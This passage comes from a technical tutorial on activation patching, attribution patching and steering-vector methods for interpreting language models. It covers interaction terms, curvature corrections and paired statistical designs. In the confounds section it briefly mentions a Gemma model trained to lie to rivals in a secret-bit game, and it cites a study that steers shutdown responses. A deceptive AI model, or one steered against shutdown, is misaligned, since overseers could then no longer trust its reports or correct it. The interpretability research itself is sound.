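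Chen and colleagues used both directions to search for circuits, which are the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the circuits found by the combined method damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. This suggests the combined method missed fewer important connections, though its circuits were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour on their own.

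These labels depend on the threshold for counting an effect. A component with a noising effect of 0.3 and a denoising effect of 2.6 would count as an ADDER at a threshold of 0.2, despite an interaction of −2.3.

### The interaction as curvature

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived the four-run decomposition for transformers. They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, though some earlier work calls the denoising effect the natural indirect effect. They also proved how the interaction depends on curvature.

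Let z' be the residual stream in the corrupted run, at the point where the component adds its output. Switching the component to clean moves the stream by δ_M, and switching everything else moves it by δ_B. The four runs therefore put the stream at the corners of a parallelogram: z', z' + δ_M, z' + δ_B and z' + δ_M + δ_B. If Ψ is the function that converts the stream into the metric, then

interaction = Ψ(z' + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z' + δ_M) − Ψ(z' + δ_B) + Ψ(z')

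For a smooth function, this equals

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. The component's effect is the change in the metric along δ_M, and the interaction is how much that effect changes as the stream moves along δ_B. Its size cannot exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature in the parallelogram. It is zero if the prompt change moves only one of the two, or if their effects add.

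This mixed curvature differs from the curvature in a paired steering experiment, which moves the stream back and forth along one direction. Suppose m describes the component and r describes the rest of the network, and each is 0 when corrupted and 1 when clean. If the metric is m × r, the interaction is 1 even though the response to m is linear for any fixed r. With m² + r as the metric, the response to m is curved but the interaction is zero.

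Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked the formula by gradually moving the patched activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts when the average curvature stays about the same.

The formula also explains why some benchmarks rarely show interactions. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know exactly what the network does. It stores each variable in a separate set of directions, so the effects of different variables usually add. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, every interaction was below 0.00001. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half the cases where patching changed the output. A patching method could therefore do well on these benchmarks and still rank components poorly in a trained language model.

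### How the corrupted prompt affects the results

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their average noising effect and again by their average denoising effect, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

| Task | Model | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
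| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | The names swap | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.10 |

They attribute the higher correlations to more similar prompts, which move the activations less. But the number of changed words is not a reliable guide, because the prompts in the greater-than task differ by only one two-digit number.

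The same reasoning may explain why *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), whose prompts differed by a single pronoun, found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect for the most important heads in GPT-2 small, which implies little interaction. But on a gender-bias task from the same research, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.603. Many heads have effects close to zero, so small interactions can reorder them, and a low rank correlation doesn't necessarily mean the largest effects disagree.

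The corrupted prompt also determines which mechanisms patching can find, because patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for their version of the task, in which the names appear in the order John, Mary, John:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Where the model represents the names themselves |
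| John and Mary … Mary | The identity and position of the correct answer |
| Mary and John … Mary | The identity of the correct answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Mechanisms that depend on a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

One suggestion is to use small changes to explore what each component does and broader changes to confirm that a proposed circuit is complete. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing words with similar ones instead of adding random noise to the embeddings. It tests only denoising and leaves the comparison with noising to later work.

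Similar prompts reduce the interaction, but they can also hide part of the mechanism. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, so the outputs of heads that detect repetition may change little. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that noising would then leave all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, outside the top 26. When the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names instead, one of these heads ranks second. A prompt pair can therefore be a poor choice even if noising and denoising agree closely.

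### Heads that each direction misses

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names for the corruption. These are some of their results, where L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero:

| Head | Role | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| L9H0 | Backup Name Mover | −0.024 | 0.076 | −0.100 |
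| L5H5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.020 | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | 1.214 | −0.021 | 1.236 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | 0.365 |

L9H9, the most powerful Name Mover, ranks first by denoising but twelfth by noising. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, while patching its corrupted output into the clean run lowers it by only 0.294.

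Noising also ranks backup heads too low. Wang and colleagues found these heads when they disabled all the Name Movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had taken over. Four of the eight backup heads they identified behave much like Name Movers, and these four rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Ranks can exaggerate the disagreement. L9H0 falls from 12th to 128th even though its two effects differ by only 0.100.

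Denoising misses heads whose output matters only in the right context. The nine heads that detect the repeated name, or help to detect it, all rank in the top 26 by noising. Only one of them, L5H5, ranks in the top 26 by denoising, in 19th place. This fits their role, because information about which name is repeated cannot help later heads copy "Mary" if the corrupted prompt does not contain "Mary".

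A negative interaction does not prove that a head is a backup for the Name Movers. A backup's noising effect should grow when the Name Movers are disabled, but for three of the four backup heads that resemble Name Movers, including L9H0, it hardly changed. L10H2 was a clearer backup, although its interaction was only −0.074. Its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Another head, L11H2, went from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping by 0.24. To identify a backup, the experimenter has to patch the suspected backup and the main component together.

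### Patching several components together

Let Y(A), Y(B) and Y(A, B) be the metric after noising A, B or both in the clean run. The combined effect is

Y(a) − Y(A, B) = noising effect of A + noising effect of B + cross-interaction

where

cross-interaction = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(a)

A negative cross-interaction means each component matters less once the other is corrupted, and a positive one means it matters more. These signs are reversed from the logic-gate table. If the output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour and corrupting the other does no further damage, so the cross-interaction is −1. If either component is enough, the cross-interaction is 1.

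Knocking out large groups of heads in GPT-2 small shows how much this matters. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from the corrupted prompt:

| Heads replaced | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the effects added, replacing all the heads would lower the logit difference by 6.19. Replacing them all actually lowered it by less than replacing the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the outside heads was −2.52. The outside heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is corrupted. Replacing them along with the circuit therefore leaves the logit difference 1.08 higher than replacing the circuit alone.

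Researchers often judge a circuit by corrupting everything outside it and measuring how much performance falls. On that test, the heads outside the circuit contribute 1.44. This result applies only while the circuit is intact, so we can't use it to predict what those heads will do when the circuit fails.

The greater-than task gives an example of overlapping components. The model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual perceptrons with their averages over prompts in which the year ends in 01. Replacing the output of the layer 1 perceptron lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and replacing that of the layer 2 perceptron lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so testing the perceptrons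 one at a time understates their joint importance.

Measuring every pair among 144 heads requires 10,296 double patches for each prompt pair, and larger groups can have interactions that pairwise tests don't detect. Even the 26 circuit heads form about 67 million possible groups. Wang and colleagues searched for groups whose removal would affect their circuit and the full model differently. The differences were small for random groups and for groups of heads with a shared role, but a targeted search found a group with a difference of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

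### Choosing which effects to report

The right effect depends on the question. The noising effect directly measures what a model loses when a component fails on a particular kind of prompt, while the denoising effect measures what the component's clean output can do in a corrupted network. "The effect of this head" could mean either, and Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity behind a claim.

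The average gives both contexts equal weight. It is also the Shapley value for two switches. The Shapley value comes from game theory and averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. The average effect of the component and the average effect of everything else add up to the total difference between the clean and corrupted runs. In the worked example, these two effects are 1.0 and 3.0. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit among the three inputs of an attention head.

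But the average can hide large differences, as these three heads from GPT-2 small show:

| Head | Role | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L7H3 | S-Inhibition | 0.505 | 0.127 | 0.32 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | 0.31 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.113 | 0.481 | 0.30 |

All three heads have almost the same average, but L7H3 matters mainly in the clean network, L10H10 matters mainly in the corrupted one, and L9H6 changes from harmful to helpful.

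Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should study the interaction instead of trying to remove it. A large interaction is a sign that a component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components, and that a ranking based on single patches may miss part of the mechanism. They follow *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which made the same case for medicine and biology and used clownfish as one example. All clownfish are born male, and in a group of males, one becomes female. Offspring require both sexes, so adding a female where there are no males produces none, and neither does removing the female from a group of males. The whole effect is an interaction, and an analysis that discarded it would miss how the fish reproduce. Similarly, almost all of L5H5's effect appears only when the rest of the network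 is clean.

The evidence for interpreting interactions this way comes mostly from one well-studied circuit, whose heads already had known roles. Even there, the sign of an interaction did not identify a head's role. Induction heads and Negative Name Movers both have positive interactions, but their cross-interactions with S-Inhibition heads have opposite signs. In a less familiar network, a large interaction would be a reason to patch components together, but it would not by itself explain what they do.

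It is most informative to report the noising effect, the denoising effect and the interaction, and the average can be calculated from the first two. With 144 heads, noising takes 146 runs per prompt pair, including the clean and corrupted runs, and adding denoising brings the total to 290. It is best to calculate the effects for each pair before averaging, because they can vary widely. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the average effect.

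## Measuring curvature along a patch

Activation patching takes a separate run for every component, which is slow in a model with thousands of attention heads or hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the gradient of the metric by the change that each patch would make:

estimate = g · δ

Here δ is the donor activation a′ minus the original activation a, and g is the gradient of the metric at a. *AtP* (2024) explains that, for one pair of prompts, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every component's effect. The estimate uses the slope at a for the whole path from a to a + δ, so it is inaccurate if the slope changes along that path.

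### The slope at the start

Let y(α) be the change in the metric when the activation moves from a to a + αδ. An ordinary patch sets α = 1, and attribution patching estimates its effect as y′(0). In the earlier example, y(α) = α − 0.4α². The slope starts at 1.0 and, because the second derivative is −0.8, falls to 0.2 by the end of the patch. Attribution patching therefore estimates an effect of 1.0, but the patch raises the metric by only 0.6.

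The reflected patch changes the metric by −1.4, so the odd part is 1.0, the same as the attribution estimate. The patch's actual effect is 0.6, and the difference of −0.4 is the even part. An experimenter who reported only the odd part would use two extra runs and get the same error as attribution patching.

Some metrics have no slope in the unaltered run. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) gives the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the original. KL divergence is zero in the unaltered run and never negative, so its gradient there is zero. Attribution patching therefore estimates every effect as zero and misses the response at small doses, which is almost purely even.

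### Comparisons with exact patches

Syed and colleagues also compared attribution scores with exact patching effects for the connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two agreed poorly, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that attribution patching made effects look about twice as large as they were.

The slope is weak evidence for that conclusion. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the two sets of scores were about equally spread out. Swapping the two variables in the regression would give a slope of 0.51 and suggest the opposite conclusion. Better evidence came from moving several outlying connections gradually from their clean to their corrupted values. The metric followed a concave curve, as in the example above, so the starting slope overestimated the effect.

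In two of three tasks, attribution patching still recovered known circuits better than an older search based on exact patches. A ranking can remain useful despite large errors in the individual scores, but not always. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two methods in π0.5, a model that controls robots (r = 0.089).

### Three ways to recover the effect

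For the quadratic example, three calculations give the correct answer of 0.6:

- adding half the second derivative to the starting slope: 1.0 − 0.4
- averaging the slopes at the two ends: (1.0 + 0.2) / 2
- taking the slope at the midpoint: 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5

They differ once the response has a cubic term. Write c for the second derivative at the start and t for the third derivative, and suppose that t is constant. Adding 0.1α³ to the example makes t equal to 0.6 and the true effect 0.7:

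| Estimate | Quadratic example | With the cubic term | Estimate minus true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting slope | 1.0 | 1.0 | −c/2 − t/6 |
| Starting slope plus c/2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −t/6 |
| Average of the end slopes | 0.6 | 0.75 | t/12 |
| Midpoint slope | 0.6 | 0.675 | −t/24 |

The end average's error is twice the size of the midpoint slope's and has the opposite sign. Simpson's rule cancels the two errors by adding the end average to twice the midpoint slope and dividing by three, which gives 0.7.

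None of these calculations saves time for a single component. The even part at full dose equals −0.4, but measuring it requires running the patch, which already gives the exact effect. Measuring the slope at the far end also requires running the patch. The midpoint slope takes a forward and a backward pass with the component half patched, whereas the full patch takes only a forward pass. Gradients are worthwhile only when one backward pass covers many components, or many directions within one activation.

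### Averaging estimates from both runs

Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts makes the far end of the path its starting point. If nothing else in the network differs between the two runs, averaging the attribution estimates from both prompts gives the average of the slopes at the two ends of the path.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) tested the predicted errors at the last layer's output for the final token, where this condition holds because the rest of the computation depends only on that vector. The tests covered 13 models and dozens of tasks, with every pair of prompts run in both orders. The end average and the midpoint slope had errors of opposite sign in 880 of 882 cases. The midpoint error was typically −0.52 times the end-average error, close to the predicted −0.5. At earlier locations in six smaller models, the midpoint estimate was closer to the exact effect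 than the starting slope was in 79 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

At those earlier locations, the rest of the network also differs between the clean and corrupted runs. The average of the two attribution estimates then approximates the average of the noising and denoising effects, and we derived from the definitions that the two averages are equal for a quadratic response. For example, if the metric is m × r, and both m and r are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the estimated noising and denoising effects of m are 1 and 0. The exact effects are the same, so both averages are 0.5. Computing the estimates for all components takes two backward passes in total.

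### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients extend the midpoint method to many points along the path. The experimenter averages the gradient at these points and multiplies the average by δ. As the number of points grows, the estimate approaches the exact effect, because the average slope times the distance equals the total change. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten points between each feature's value and zero.

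The estimate depends on the placement of the points. In the quadratic example, ten points at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9 give an estimate of 0.64. Moving each point to the middle of its interval gives exactly 0.6.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that a single gradient fails when the slope at the clean activation is close to zero, even if the activation matters a lot. For example, the earlier rectified linear unit with an input of −1 has a starting slope of zero, but a dose of 2 raises its output by 1. With ten midpoints, half the slopes are 0 and half are 1, so averaging them gives the correct estimate, 0.5 × 2 = 1.

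This works for an isolated patch only if the experimenter moves one component at a time and leaves the others clean. Moving all the components together takes much less compute, since ten gradients are then enough for the whole network, but it includes interactions between components. For a quadratic response, moving them together again gives the average of the noising and denoising effects.

### The Hessian-vector product correction

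Another way to correct the estimate is to calculate the second derivative. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. For an activation with 3,584 entries, it has about 12.8 million. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, avoid building it:

1. Calculate the gradient g and keep the record of the operations that produced it.
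2. Differentiate g · δ with respect to the activation. The result is the vector Hδ.
3. Multiply Hδ by δ to get δᵀHδ, the second derivative along the patch.

The corrected estimate is

g · δ + δᵀHδ / 2

In the quadratic example, this is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The error remaining after the correction is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L bounds how quickly the Hessian changes along the path. In timing tests on three models, the correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

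For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each. The bound on the error then shrinks as 1/K². In the cubic example, the error is 0.1 with one step and 0.004 with five. But five steps take ten backward passes, and ten midpoint gradients would reduce the error to 0.00025, so second derivatives are not always more accurate for the same number of backward passes.

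Batching the correction can also introduce error. Zhang and Wang describe calculating a single Hδ for all the components and reading each component's correction from its part of the result, but that part includes the component's interactions with every other component as well as its own curvature. For example, when the metric is m × r, it is linear in m, so attribution patching is exact for a patch to m alone, but the batched correction would halve the estimate.

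*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) also tests a method that removes the interactions on average. The method multiplies each component's δ by a random sign before calculating the product, then multiplies that component's part of the result by the same sign. The component's own curvature keeps its sign, while each interaction is equally likely to be positive or negative. As with simultaneous perturbation, the interactions become noise, with variance equal to the sum of their squares divided by the number of draws.

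### Local and downstream curvature

Some earlier corrections adjusted the gradient only at particular operations, such as the softmax in an attention head. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the rest of the network. For neurons, they compared the second derivative of the metric with f″(z), the curvature of the neuron's activation function f at its input z. The metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting with f″(z)δ²/2 produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction.

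This comparison is harsh on local methods. If G is the metric as a function of the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = G″ f′² + G′ f″

The local formula leaves out both G″ and G′, the effect of the neuron's output on the metric. A fairer test would use G′f″, which ordinary backpropagation can compute.

In the same study, attribution patching on neurons in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters had a median error of 35.4 per cent for patches just before the activation function and 6.2 per cent for patches just after it. Only the activation function lies between these points, so it probably caused most of the larger error.

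The argument is stronger for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patched each head's output just before a linear projection into the residual stream, so any curvature had to arise later in the network.

### Accuracy and cost

The main tests measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects across all heads. Here IOI is the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", and each column after the first gives the error of one method:

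| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
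| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

The correction worked well on most of the name tasks but poorly on factual completion, where the corrupted prompt contained a random token. Zhang and Wang also report that one step reduced the median relative error across all attention heads by 72 to 90 per cent. Most heads already had small errors, however. In GPT-2, the median fell from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent, while the error on the five most important heads fell only from 18.1 to 12.0 per cent on IOI.

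On the Pythia name task, the single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps reduced the error to 18.0 per cent, below the 22.3 per cent of ordinary attribution patching. Zhang and Wang note that five steps, which take ten backward passes per head, were more accurate than integrated gradients with 35 points, which had an error of 18.5 per cent. But integrated gradients with only ten points had an even lower error, 17.3 per cent. Extra points should bring the estimate closer to the exact effect, so much of the remaining error probably has another cause, such as rounding or a mismatch between the path and the reference patch. When both methods used ten passes, they tied on seven of nine tasks and the five-step correction was more accurate on the other two.

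Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on the largest models because they estimated it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Exact patching would need only 1,024 forward passes, which makes it the more relevant comparison. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task.

Most of the tests changed a single token, and none of the models had more than nine billion parameters. A smaller test swapped whole names, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The one-step correction reduced the average error by 54 per cent in GPT-2 and 59 per cent in Pythia-410M.

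### Correcting estimates with exact patches

A few exact patches can sometimes improve attribution estimates more than second derivatives do. Zhang and colleagues found that on a single prompt, most neurons' attribution errors had the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons exactly and added the median error to the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons. They used the rest of their 256 patches per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates.

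In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. It was also more accurate than the Hessian-vector corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested. Corrections learned on some prompts did not always improve accuracy on others. They reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completion, but raised it by 52 per cent on the name task in a Qwen model.

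Errors that share a sign could come from a common even effect, such as a drop in the metric whenever anything disturbs the network. Running reflected patches on the same sample would test this explanation.

### The reliability score and the even-to-odd ratio

To decide which estimates need correcting, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order correction by the size of the original estimate:

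reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

Despite its name, a higher score means a less reliable estimate. If we divide the even-to-odd ratio by the dose, the result approaches this score as the dose shrinks towards zero, a link that we derived from the definitions. Along the patch, y′(0) = g · δ and y″(0) = δᵀHδ. For a smooth response with a nonzero slope,

R(α) = |E(α)| / |O(α)| = |y″(0)α²/2 + …| / |y′(0)α + …|

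Dividing by α and letting it shrink towards zero gives

R(α) / α → |y″(0)| / (2 |y′(0)|)

which is the reliability score. For an exactly quadratic response, R(α)/α equals the score at every positive dose. The score in the running example is 0.4. With the cubic term added, R(α)/α is 0.364 at a dose of 1, 0.390 at 0.5 and 0.3996 at 0.1.

If higher-order terms are negligible, a score of 0.3 means that one of the two opposite patches has 1.3 times the estimated effect and the other has 0.7 times.

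Zhang and Wang recommend a threshold of about 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89 per cent of the estimates with errors above 50 per cent. However, it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and about two thirds of those flags were false alarms. The score was much more accurate when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects.

The score can flag a poor estimate that the correction only partly fixes. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The head's score of 1.32 clearly indicated that this estimate was unreliable. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but still missed almost half the effect.

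On an activation plateau, the gap can be far larger. In the made-up plateau from earlier, a patch that corresponds to a dose of 3 has a score of 7.5 and a true effect of 3.97, but a corrected estimate of only 0.02. The score shows that the slope is changing, but the local curvature is a poor guide to how high the response will rise.

### Checking curvature with two forward passes

Calculating second derivatives can be impractical because it uses extra memory and some fast attention code supports only one backward pass. We propose using a pair of opposite patches instead. If y(0) is already known, running the model at a + αδ and a − αδ gives O and E, and R(α)/α approximates the reliability score.

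At a dose of 1, one of these runs is the ordinary patch, so the experimenter learns the exact effect and no longer needs the estimate. The reflected run then helps to explain the error:

true effect − estimate = E(1) + [O(1) − g · δ]

In the cubic example, the error of −0.3 consists of −0.4 from the even part and 0.1 from the odd cubic term. Repeating this decomposition on a sample of components would show whether curvature explains most of attribution patching's errors in a particular model and task.

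This measurement requires a run with the reflected activation, which may be unlike anything the network normally produces. A smaller dose keeps both activations closer to the original and approximates the score better, but the even part shrinks as α² and may become too small to distinguish from rounding error. One check is to halve the dose once and recalculate R(α)/α. If the two values agree, the pair is probably measuring local curvature. If they differ widely, neither the score nor a one-step correction is likely to describe the full patch.

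## Controls, pairing and statistical analysis

### Effects that reverse with the vector

An unwanted effect that reverses along with the vector stays in the odd part, as with the unbalanced contrasts described earlier. In multiple-choice tests, one such effect is a push towards one answer letter.

Suppose that a dose of 1 raises the logit of the answer that matches the concept by 0.6 relative to the other answer, and also raises the logit of "A" by 0.5 relative to "B". The metric is the logit of the matching answer minus that of the other. It changes as follows:

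| Dose | Letter of the matching answer | Change in the metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |
| 1 | B | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| −1 | A | −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1 |
| −1 | B | −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1 |

If the matching answer is always "A", half the difference between the two doses is 1.1, nearly twice the concept effect. The even part is zero, so nothing looks wrong. Swapping the options adds a second switch, and signed sums like those for parity channels separate the two effects:

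concept effect = (1.1 + 0.1 + 1.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.6

letter effect = (1.1 − 0.1 + 1.1 − 0.1) / 4 = 0.5

A letter preference that the model has without steering is less of a problem, because it cancels from the odd part if it adds the same amount to the metric at every dose.

Swapping the answers between "A" and "B" also changes which answer comes first, so it cannot separate the effect of the letter from the effect of position. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, varied the two separately. Their models chose between options J and P in simple two-player games. Each game had four versions, one for each combination of two letter assignments and two orders in the question. They steered the models with a vector for the payoff advantage of one action. Removing the part of the vector that directly favoured one letter left most of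 the steering effect at layer 65 but eliminated nearly all of it at layer 79 of 80, so the effect at layer 79 was mainly a push towards a letter.

Averaging over orders has limits. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, prove that averaging logits over balanced orders cancels position effects if those effects add to the logits independently of the answers' content. Averaging can also conceal a bias. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) considers a model that follows the letter instead of the option it stands for. A model that always chose "A" would pick each option half the time over both orders, as would a model with no preference. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) scores every scenario in both orders and notes that this exposes order effects but does not eliminate the bias. Studies should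 therefore report results for each order as well as the average.

### Confounds that a new format does not remove

Some confounds are built into the contrast used to derive the vector. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a direction fitted to those trials could represent either one.

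In a Gemma model trained to lie to rivals, a classifier fitted only on ally trials ranked rival trials almost perfectly backwards, placing a trial with a true bit of 1 above one with a true bit of 0 only 0.6 per cent of the time. A classifier fitted on both kinds of trial ranked them correctly every time, though it had about twice as much data. A vector built from ally trials could represent either the true bit or the bit the model reports. Reversing the vector would reverse both, so only trials on which the two differ can show which one it represents.

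A vector can also track the probability the model already assigns to an answer. Yu and colleagues built a vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers, then used it to steer a four-billion-parameter Gemma model on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already assigned a higher probability, even when that answer was wrong.

Suppose a dose of α multiplies the initial logit difference between the correct and wrong answers by 1 + 0.2α. At a dose of 1, the odd part is 0.6 for a question that starts at 3 and −0.6 for a question that starts at −3. If 80 per cent of the questions start at 3 and the rest at −3, the average odd part is 0.36, and the vector appears to promote correct answers. Calculating the odd part separately for questions that the model initially gets right and wrong would show that the vector instead strengthens whichever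 answer the model already favours.

The metric may combine two behaviours that both reverse. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) identifies this problem in BBQ, a test of social bias that includes "unknown" among its answers. When a question gives too little information to choose a person, the bias score depends partly on how often the model chooses one anyway. Suppose the model picks a person on half the questions and those choices have a bias of 0.4, so the combined score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If a positive dose lowers the answer rate to 0.3 and a negative dose raises it to 0.7, the scores become 0.12 and 0.28. The odd part is −0.08, even though the bias in the model's choices is still 0.4. Reporting the answer rate separately would show this.

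### How pairing reduces variance

The odd and even parts vary between prompts, and an experimenter usually wants their average over many prompts. Using the same prompts for both doses can make that average much more precise.

Let each dose's response have variance σ² across prompts, and let ρ be the correlation between the responses to +α and −α. The variance of half their difference is

Var(O) = (σ² + σ² − 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 − ρ) / 2

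The variance of their average is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

With different prompts for the two doses, ρ would be zero, and the odd part and the average would each have variance σ²/2. With shared prompts and ρ = 0.9, the odd part's variance falls to 0.05σ², so a tenth as many prompts per dose give the same precision. The variance of the average rises to 0.95σ².

The even part also subtracts y(0). If the unsteered run uses the same prompts, and its response has the same variance and the same correlation with the other two, then

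Var(E) = σ²(1 + ρ)/2 + σ² − 2ρσ² = 3σ²(1 − ρ) / 2

The variance of the even part is three times that of the odd part for any ρ below 1, so an experimenter needs three times as many prompts to measure the even part equally well. If y(0) came from different prompts, the variance of the even part at a correlation of 0.9 would be 1.95σ² instead of 0.15σ².

Pairing removes differences between prompts' baselines, but not differences in how prompts respond to steering. If a prompt's two responses are b + s and b − s, where b is its baseline and s its steering effect, then the odd part (half their difference) is s. The baseline cancels, but the variance of s across prompts remains.

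Confidence intervals should preserve the pairing. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used a paired bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement, keeps each question's steered and unsteered results together, and recalculates the average, repeating this 10,000 times. Ferraz and colleagues drew whole games, with all four versions of each, because the versions are repeated measurements and not independent samples. If the four versions always gave the same result, treating them as independent would make the standard error half its correct size.

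### Shared random seeds

When a model samples text, an experimenter can start both runs in a pair with the same random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. The runs usually choose the same tokens at first. After the first difference, the draws apply to different contexts and the texts can diverge quickly. If runs that still match have a 1 per cent chance of differing at each token, about 37 per cent of pairs will still match after 100 tokens, but almost none will after 1,000.

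Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide data in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* for checking how much shared seeds help. They used a vector to steer a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model while it wrote stories of about 1,200 tokens. The vector was meant to change the share of "social events", their term for events that alter relationships between characters. They used the same 100 seeds for the unsteered stories, both signs of the vector and one random direction, at six dose settings from 1 to 32.

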